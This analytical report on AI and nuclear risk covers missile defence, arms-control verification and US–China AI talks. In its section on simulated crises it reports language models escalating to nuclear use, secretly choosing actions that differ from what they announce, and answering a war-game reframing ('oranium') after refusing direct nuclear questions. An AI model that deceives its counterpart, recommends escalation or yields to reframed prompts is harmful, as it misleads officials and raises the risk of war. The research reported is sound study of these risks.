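A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them. AI could speed up the predictions and help tell warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data on what a rival's decoys look like, and the rival could disguise them or mislead observers during tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

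Even a mediocre missile defence becomes more threatening when the attacker strikes first. If the defence stops each missile 80% of the time, about 60 of 300 retaliating missiles would get through. If a first strike has already destroyed 295 of them, the same defence has a 33% chance of stopping all five that remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The main obstacle to better missile defence has been cost, and Pimpale thinks AI could remove it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender has the advantage. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

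That example requires a hundredfold fall in price, whereas Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall in military costs, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. His evidence from two rocket launch companies supports a smaller fall. Research and administration account for between about half and two-thirds of their spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all that work for free. He gives two reasons to expect a larger fall. Much of the remaining cost is also office work, and some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 although their materials may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold fall would also require large savings in manufacturing.

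A rival could also avoid the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it says can travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory before a war.

### Whether the defender can adapt in time

All these countermeasures take time, so Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. A state can see a rival launching thousands of satellites or filling the sea with sensors, and has years to respond. It may not notice that the rival has become much better at analysing images it already collects, because that change is entirely in software. A sudden improvement could expose a state's trucks before the state knew to move them differently.

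Winter-Levy and Lalwani still expect armed forces and political leaders to adopt such a breakthrough slowly. A president would have to believe that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon, then launch hundreds of nuclear warheads on that basis. Pimpale thinks leaders could become less reluctant to launch, because more accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads with little fallout. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

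A state that falls behind in AI could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI projects or seek a treaty. Pimpale argues that more missiles help only until the leader can counter them more cheaply, that sabotage must come before the lead is large, and that the leader has little reason to sign a treaty that benefits only the other side. His argument about treaties is too strong, because the leader also has something to gain. If the state that is behind is frightened, it may disperse its weapons, keep them on higher alert and plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the first enemy warhead lands. Each of these steps makes an accidental nuclear war against the leader more likely.

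If AI made one country better at targeting another's nuclear weapons, the second might build more of them or even consider striking first. RAND workshops had raised this concern by 2018, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). States may take these steps whether or not their fear of a rival's AI is justified, so AI could threaten crisis stability years before it is able to disarm a nuclear power.

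### Faster decisions and a false report

AI can also affect nuclear war through the information that reaches leaders. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, while a land-based intercontinental missile takes about three times as long to reach its target. Software that interpreted the warning data in seconds might give a president more time to think, but only if the interpretation was right and the president did not decide sooner.

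Armed forces already use AI to speed up other decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon used a program called Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and choose weapons in its 2026 campaign against Iran.

During that campaign, an AI error nearly led to a confrontation with China, according to a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence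 report, which officers treated like any other.

Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials reread the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

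Boarding a ship is much less serious than launching a missile, so the source may have exaggerated. People also caught the mistake, but they did so late because the standard format hid that a chatbot had done the analysis. Officers dealing with a missile warning would have only minutes to make the same discovery.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Governments might also ask AI for advice in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested language models in simplified conflicts and found that several tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human national security experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

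*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

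The table shows how often each model reached different levels of escalation, as a share of its games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program's accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action or threat. Both sides issued nuclear threats and alerts in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

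GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. A tester who tried it only in open-ended crises would have thought it too cautious. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

These rates do not predict how often a government would use nuclear weapons. Payne wrote scenarios in which retreat had serious consequences, gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and played only 21 games. No real cities were at stake, and the models may have treated the crisis as a contest to win. In a government, a model would more likely advise officials than replace them, and its influence would depend on whether they trusted it.

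How researchers ask the question also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects such decisions. Several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a fictional contest over a resource called "oranium". An official whose direct question might be refused might therefore get a plan by asking for help with a war game.

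The experiments are better evidence of how models give advice than of how a war would unfold. They give armed forces good reason to test a model under deadlines and with differently worded prompts before using it, and to be suspicious if it never recommends a concession.

### The 2024 statement on human control

The American and Chinese governments have agreed that a person should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The process began in 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and authorised talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, disappointed the Americans. The Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regarded any American proposal to restrict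 a technology as a trap.

In Peru that November, the two sides nevertheless agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could do something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until Mythos Preview appeared in 2026.

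The accord's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to interpret missile warnings, track the other's submarines, choose targets or recommend a launch. A president would comply with the wording even if he or she had five minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation and saw only the evidence the system had selected.

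The accord also does not define "human control". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or means of holding each other to account, and have not held sustained discussions on how to put it into practice.

Neither country can verify the other's compliance. A missile looks the same from a satellite whether a person or a program can order its launch. Inspectors would have to examine the secret command network, and the country could still change the software after they left. An exercise would not prove how the system would behave in a war either.

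The promise depends instead on each government's reluctance to let a machine start a nuclear war. That reluctance is probably strong in peacetime. It would be weaker in a government that expected an attack to kill its leaders or cut its communications, because automation might then seem the only way to retaliate. Better protection for command networks would therefore support the promise more than stricter wording would.

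### The declaration of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reported. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985.

Interfax's *Декларация глав России, Китая и США* (2026) gives the declaration's full text in Russian. The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined oil products, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth contains the sentence on nuclear war and promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. None of the four mentions AI, so the declaration does not extend the 2024 statement to Russia.

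Although New START had expired in February, the leaders did not commit to a treaty and set no deadline or format for the dialogue, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. HeadTopics' *Trump Xi Putin Issue Peace Declaration at APEC 2026 Summit* (2026) reported that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply.

The promised dialogue could still be useful if officials include AI in it. They might begin by promising not to hack each other's nuclear command networks, which would protect all three countries from a mistaken launch. They could not verify that promise either, but a government that found an intruder in its network would at least know the rival had broken its word.

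## Treaties that limited weapons both sides already had

The New START treaty capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. It was the latest in a series of agreements since the 1920s under which rivals kept powerful weapons but accepted limits on them. Negotiators had to limit something that each side could count inside the other's territory, and much of a treaty's success depended on what they chose.

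| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and press reports | Japan gave notice in 1934; the limits lapsed in 1936 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Its term ran out in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Missile-defence sites and interceptors | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
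| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No agreed method | Still in force, despite large Soviet violations |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | Inspections, exchanged data and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
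| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanged data and satellites | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

### Battleships and missile launchers

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to cap their fleets. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (the largest warships), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The powers scrapped dozens of ships, including some still under construction.

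The treaty had no inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that it didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could easily watch. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the British Admiralty thought any large excess would soon become obvious. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that built airliners could switch to building bombers.

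The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held for more than a decade, although navies spent some of the savings on cruisers, which the treaty did not cap in number. Japan increasingly resented its smaller share and eventually left the treaty.

In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A satellite could photograph a silo but could not count the warheads on the missile inside. A state with 1,000 launchers could replace single-warhead missiles with missiles carrying three warheads each, tripling its warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement. Both superpowers added warheads this way during the 1970s.

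An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in the 1960s. Coe and Vaynman think that SALT I later succeeded because satellites had improved. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which Vaynman wrote with Volpe, instead attributes the success to American analysts being able to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets easily. In the early 1960s, both used the same boosters and similar launch pads. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The difference between these explanations matters for AI because better sensors will not help much if military and civilian systems remain alike.

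The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, limited each side to two missile-defence sites and later to one, with 100 interceptors. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), President Nixon's negotiators wanted disarmament, stability and an American advantage at the same time. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States decided it needed defences against smaller nuclear powers.

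### Inspectors and neutron detectors

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, an entire class of weapon that both had already deployed. Satellites could not verify this on their own, because the missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants. The final treaty let inspectors visit listed sites and keep a permanent watch outside one factory on each side.

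*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors used a detector to measure the different pattern of neutrons from each. They could identify the missile while learning very little about how its warheads worked.

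Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could hide under covers. Suppose that a state has 400 missiles and that inspectors check 10 of them at random each year. Their chance of catching a violation within a year depends on its size:

Extra warheads on 10 missiles: 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

Extra warheads on 100 missiles: 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Inspectors would probably miss a small violation, but it would hardly affect the balance between two arsenals of 1,550 warheads. They would almost certainly catch one large enough to matter. A small violation of a limit on AI models would matter much more, because a single hidden copy of a model's weights may be all a state needs.

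Politics, rather than any failure of its methods, ended New START. In 2021 the Biden administration extended the treaty for five years without conditions, although CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons outside the treaty. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty allowed only one extension, and it expired without a replacement.

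### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole category of weapon but gives nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

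Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Companies as well as states do the relevant work, laboratories all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three reasons also apply to AI. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets.

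The convention may still have discouraged other countries from building such weapons. But it did not restrain a superpower that wanted them, and for years that country's rivals only suspected that it was building them.

### How much cheating inspectors need to catch

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly deals with states that have no nuclear weapons, so its inspections, known as safeguards, do not limit a rival's arsenal. They are still relevant because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries them out, had to decide how much cheating to look for and how quickly to find it.

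The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iran's 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium, which inspectors lost track of in 2025, came to about ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a loss within about the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, which is one month for the most readily usable kinds. Early detection gives other states a response window, or time to act before a breakout (a sudden or secret advance past an agreed limit) becomes decisive.

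An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of computing power in a similar way. Suppose a forbidden model takes 3 million chip-days to train. A state could train it in 30 days with 100,000 hidden chips or in 300 days with 10,000, so inspectors who came less often would have to look for smaller diversions.

The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, but the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling. At the rate researchers measured for image recognition, the 30-day threshold would drop from 100,000 chips to about 6,000 in three years. A fixed cap on chips would weaken much as the SALT I cap on launchers did when each missile could carry more warheads. If the state already had the forbidden model's weights, it would need only enough chips to run the model.

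### Why states refuse inspections

States usually arm without agreed limits, although such limits could often save both sides money. Safeguards and INF inspections were exceptions. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why limits are rare, since a state could let its rival inspect its weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to attack.

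In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains and losses, the first state will keep its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds before the monitoring state can react, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the first state loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

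Suppose S is 20, G is 100, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The right-hand side is 9, and τ must be at least 39% to deter cheating. If satellites have only a 20% chance of detecting cheating, the monitoring state needs inspectors as well. But the monitoring state must also prefer the deal to an attack. If the deal is worth 30 to it, and inspections reveal so many weaknesses that the value of attacking rises from 10 to 40, it will attack. The other state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out.

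This problem did not arise with battleships because they took so long to build. If λ, the chance that a state gains the new capability before its rival can react, is only 2%, the right-hand side falls to 1, and a 20% chance of detection is more than enough. With software, λ may be much higher. At 50%, the right-hand side rises to 49, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 20 even with certain detection, so no amount of inspection would make the deal work at these values. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is slow enough to keep λ small, which is reasonable for missiles and data centres but less so for a software update.

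Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to his palaces and to the office that hid his weapons work, which also ran his bodyguard. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. Washington took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between proving he had disarmed and protecting himself. That is hard to accept, because removing Saddam had been American policy since 1998, whatever weapons he had.

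The argument works better for the 1930s, when Britain opposed inspections of its army and air force because its stocks were dangerously low and it did not want France to discover how little help it could send.

The trade-off cannot be the only reason that agreements are rare. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that the design of inspections matters only if both sides are open to a deal, and argues that they do not currently seem to be. Coe and Vaynman also show that the trade-off can change. The INF negotiators eased it by replacing unlimited inspections with monitoring at a factory gate, using a sensor.

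### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe extend this reasoning to technologies with both military and civilian uses, which nearly all technologies have. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy depend on the technology. A treaty needs more inspection when the uses look alike, and each inspection reveals more about things the treaty doesn't cover when the technology is widely used. They classify 24 technologies by these two measures.

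| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several treaties | Warships, aircraft and tanks: treaties with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaties with thorough inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites and modern biotechnology: almost no treaties |

Arms control rarely succeeds when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose other military secrets, a combination known as a "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the one partial exception, and it has no means of verification. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States thought that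 it could not verify a ban without inspections, but that inspections would expose its most sensitive military technology. Civilian and military uses of nuclear plants are just as hard to tell apart, but inspectors who visit a plant learn little about the country's army. In 1967, West Germany worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would expose its wider defences.

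Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. But they treat AI as a single technology, and the prospects for limits differ between its components.

Limits on model weights would be hard to verify because frontier models have both civilian and military uses, and a rival that examined a model closely enough to check it might be able to copy it. Limits on military software would be no easier to verify, since the software may look like a civilian program and an inspector who studied it could learn how to defeat the weapon that uses it.

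Chips are more promising, because an agreement could limit their number regardless of what they are used for. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments in the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked the ban without inspections, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on every large collection of AI chips would also be fairly easy to check, but it would restrict hospitals, banks and research laboratories. To exempt civilian work, governments would again have to distinguish it from military work, which requires technical checks on how the chips are used.

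### The debate over nuclear lessons for AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present. It concludes that a limit works only if states want it and it is feasible. Whether states want it depends above all on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but they are also much more useful, and the nuclear powers have kept them while most states have given up gas. Whether a limit is feasible depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply with it, whether they can check each other's compliance, and how many of them must take part.

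Frontier AI is harder to limit because every major power wants it, but an agreement between the United States and China alone could accomplish a great deal. The United States and the Soviet Union followed very complicated rules during the Cold War, partly because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. However, a similar deal on AI would not cover published models.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest basing limits on features that outsiders can observe. States worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run, just as earlier treaties banned missiles regardless of their warheads. To limit the software itself, they suggest using devices that monitor it continuously or building the code permanently into hardware. Continuous monitoring is risky because an ordinary update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm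 and look like a violation.

Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in a 2023 study of nuclear verification. He thought that, with enough preparation, checking limits on large-scale AI development could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. States would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, so they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. His case applies mainly to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and much less to a finished model.

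Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, accept that arms control has reduced nuclear dangers but think it is unprepared for AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. No comparable measurement shows whether a model will behave dangerously, and attempts to read a model's intentions from its internal workings have not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states could measure compute, and propose research into whether more compute makes military AI more dangerous.

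The proposal would limit compute only for military AI, to spare the civilian economy, which again raises the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI. Counting chips is also an imperfect substitute for the neutron detector used under the INF Treaty, which directly distinguished permitted missiles from banned ones. A chip count shows how large a model someone could train, but not what the model can do.

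Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI. They argue that counting and capping works for weapons, but that AI is a general-purpose technology whose users can switch from legal work to cybercrime within hours without changing anything an inspector could count. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them.) They also expect China to cheat while American courts make the United States comply. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

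Their first objection is strong against any attempt to count models but weaker against a cap on chips, which they also want to control. Export controls require tracking where the chips go, and some of that information could support a treaty. Their policy is also temporary by the estimates they cite, in which American control over these supplies loses half its strength in five to ten years. The policy does nothing about the models China already has.

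Cheating is a real danger, but it has often been easier to detect than to punish. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War knew about and did not stop. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published their article, argues that Washington tends to ignore violations to protect negotiations. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this view. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay may be tolerable when the violation is one new type of cruise missile, but the parties to an AI agreement might have only months to respond.

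### Ideas that transfer, ideas that need changing and ideas that fail

The SALT I method of counting large visible objects in place of hidden ones transfers best to AI. States could count data centres as they once counted silos, and promise not to conceal them or interfere with the satellites that monitor them. The INF idea of a sensor that reveals a single fact also transfers in principle, though engineers would have to build a chip sensor that both governments trusted.

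Nuclear safeguards would need more changes to work for AI. An AI agreement could adopt the "significant quantity" threshold, but officials would have to lower it regularly as training became more efficient, and both governments would have to accept each change. Occasional visits would work better for counting chips than for checking software, because a state can replace software between visits.

A cap on chips would also have to settle each side's share. The Washington treaty gave Japan three-fifths of the American tonnage, and Japan came to see this as an insult. China might object in the same way to a ratio based on how many chips each side has now, while the United States would see little reason to offer equal shares. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China already seems unwilling to discuss nuclear limits until it has caught up.

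Elimination worked for INF missiles, but it fails for AI model weights because a state cannot prove that it has deleted the last copy. A cap on the number of copies fails for the same reason. A bare promise not to build dangerous models would leave each side knowing as little about the other's compliance as the Biological Weapons Convention did.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend agreements on behaviour instead of possession. States could promise to spare civilian infrastructure, as *Before parity* proposed, and a power grid failure would be visible without inspecting a model. The victim would still have to prove who was responsible, and would discover the violation only after the damage. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, also favours starting with small reciprocal steps to reduce risk, which the nuclear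 powers used alongside their limits on weapons. Hotlines and incident agreements are among the easiest steps to arrange, because neither side has to reveal or give up a weapon.

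## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. The channel would be a confidence-building measure that would not limit either country's chips or models, so it could work as well after a rival has advanced AI as before. But two months later the governments had not explained who would run it, what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report.

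### From Geneva to Washington

When Biden met Xi at Woodside in 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed a kind of hotline for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes, but the talks soon turned to export controls. After that, the two countries reached only one agreement before Biden left office, a November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

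Former American officials disagree about why Geneva went badly. Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, thinks Chinese leaders did not take AGI as seriously as Americans did. Chinese companies were using AI in factories and services, so losing control of a far more capable system seemed remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested. He says Chinese developers follow American work closely, and that some have said they may never catch up because they lack compute. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have understood the danger but cared more about chips.

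Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 alarmed both governments. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, American officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of a channel. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese commentators, by contrast, thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the advantage (Asia Times, 2026). Each side could therefore present the talks at home as a sign of its own strength.

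Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September, and the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and placed it under the existing arrangements for trade talks. That was convenient because Bessent and He already met regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI incidents.

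On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reported. The two governments then announced nearly the same commitments in different words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

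| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text does not restrict the channel to systems far more capable than humans.

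China also described a broader aim than the US did in its account of the leaders' meeting. It said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", as War on the Rocks notes, whereas the US referred to exchanging views. The governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They did not say which channel they would use for a warning if an AI system caused a military incident.

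### The November meetings

The two sides had two months to turn the announcement into a working arrangement. Bessent and He spoke by video on 6 November, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), mentions only trade and China's concern about new American restrictions. Four days later, in a speech in New York about relations with China, Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

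Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. A few days earlier he had told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", according to *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* (The Indian Express). These statements are compatible if he objects to international rules but not to safeguards that Washington chooses for itself. In that case, he would probably accept an incident channel but not an international licensing system for AI models.

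Some reports said the presidents had gone further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) based its headline on an NBC interview in which Trump said it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but also that "we didn't get into the definition". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. At most, the presidents agreed that guardrails were a good idea, but they did not agree on any specific ones.

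Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Relying on this claimed agreement before China confirms it would be unwise.

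The incident channel advanced little. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it after the meeting as an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two sides to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that dialogue took place. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

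### How Cold War channels worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The hotline the two governments set up the following year shortened the delay. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time to work and leaders time to think.

American presidents used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The message was useful partly because Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could check it by watching what the aircraft did.

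The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft, which often harassed each other and sometimes collided. It did not limit the size of either fleet. It required commanders to keep a safe distance, signal what they were about to do and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints, so most disputes never reached political leaders. The rules were also easy to apply because both crews could see a gun turn towards a ship.

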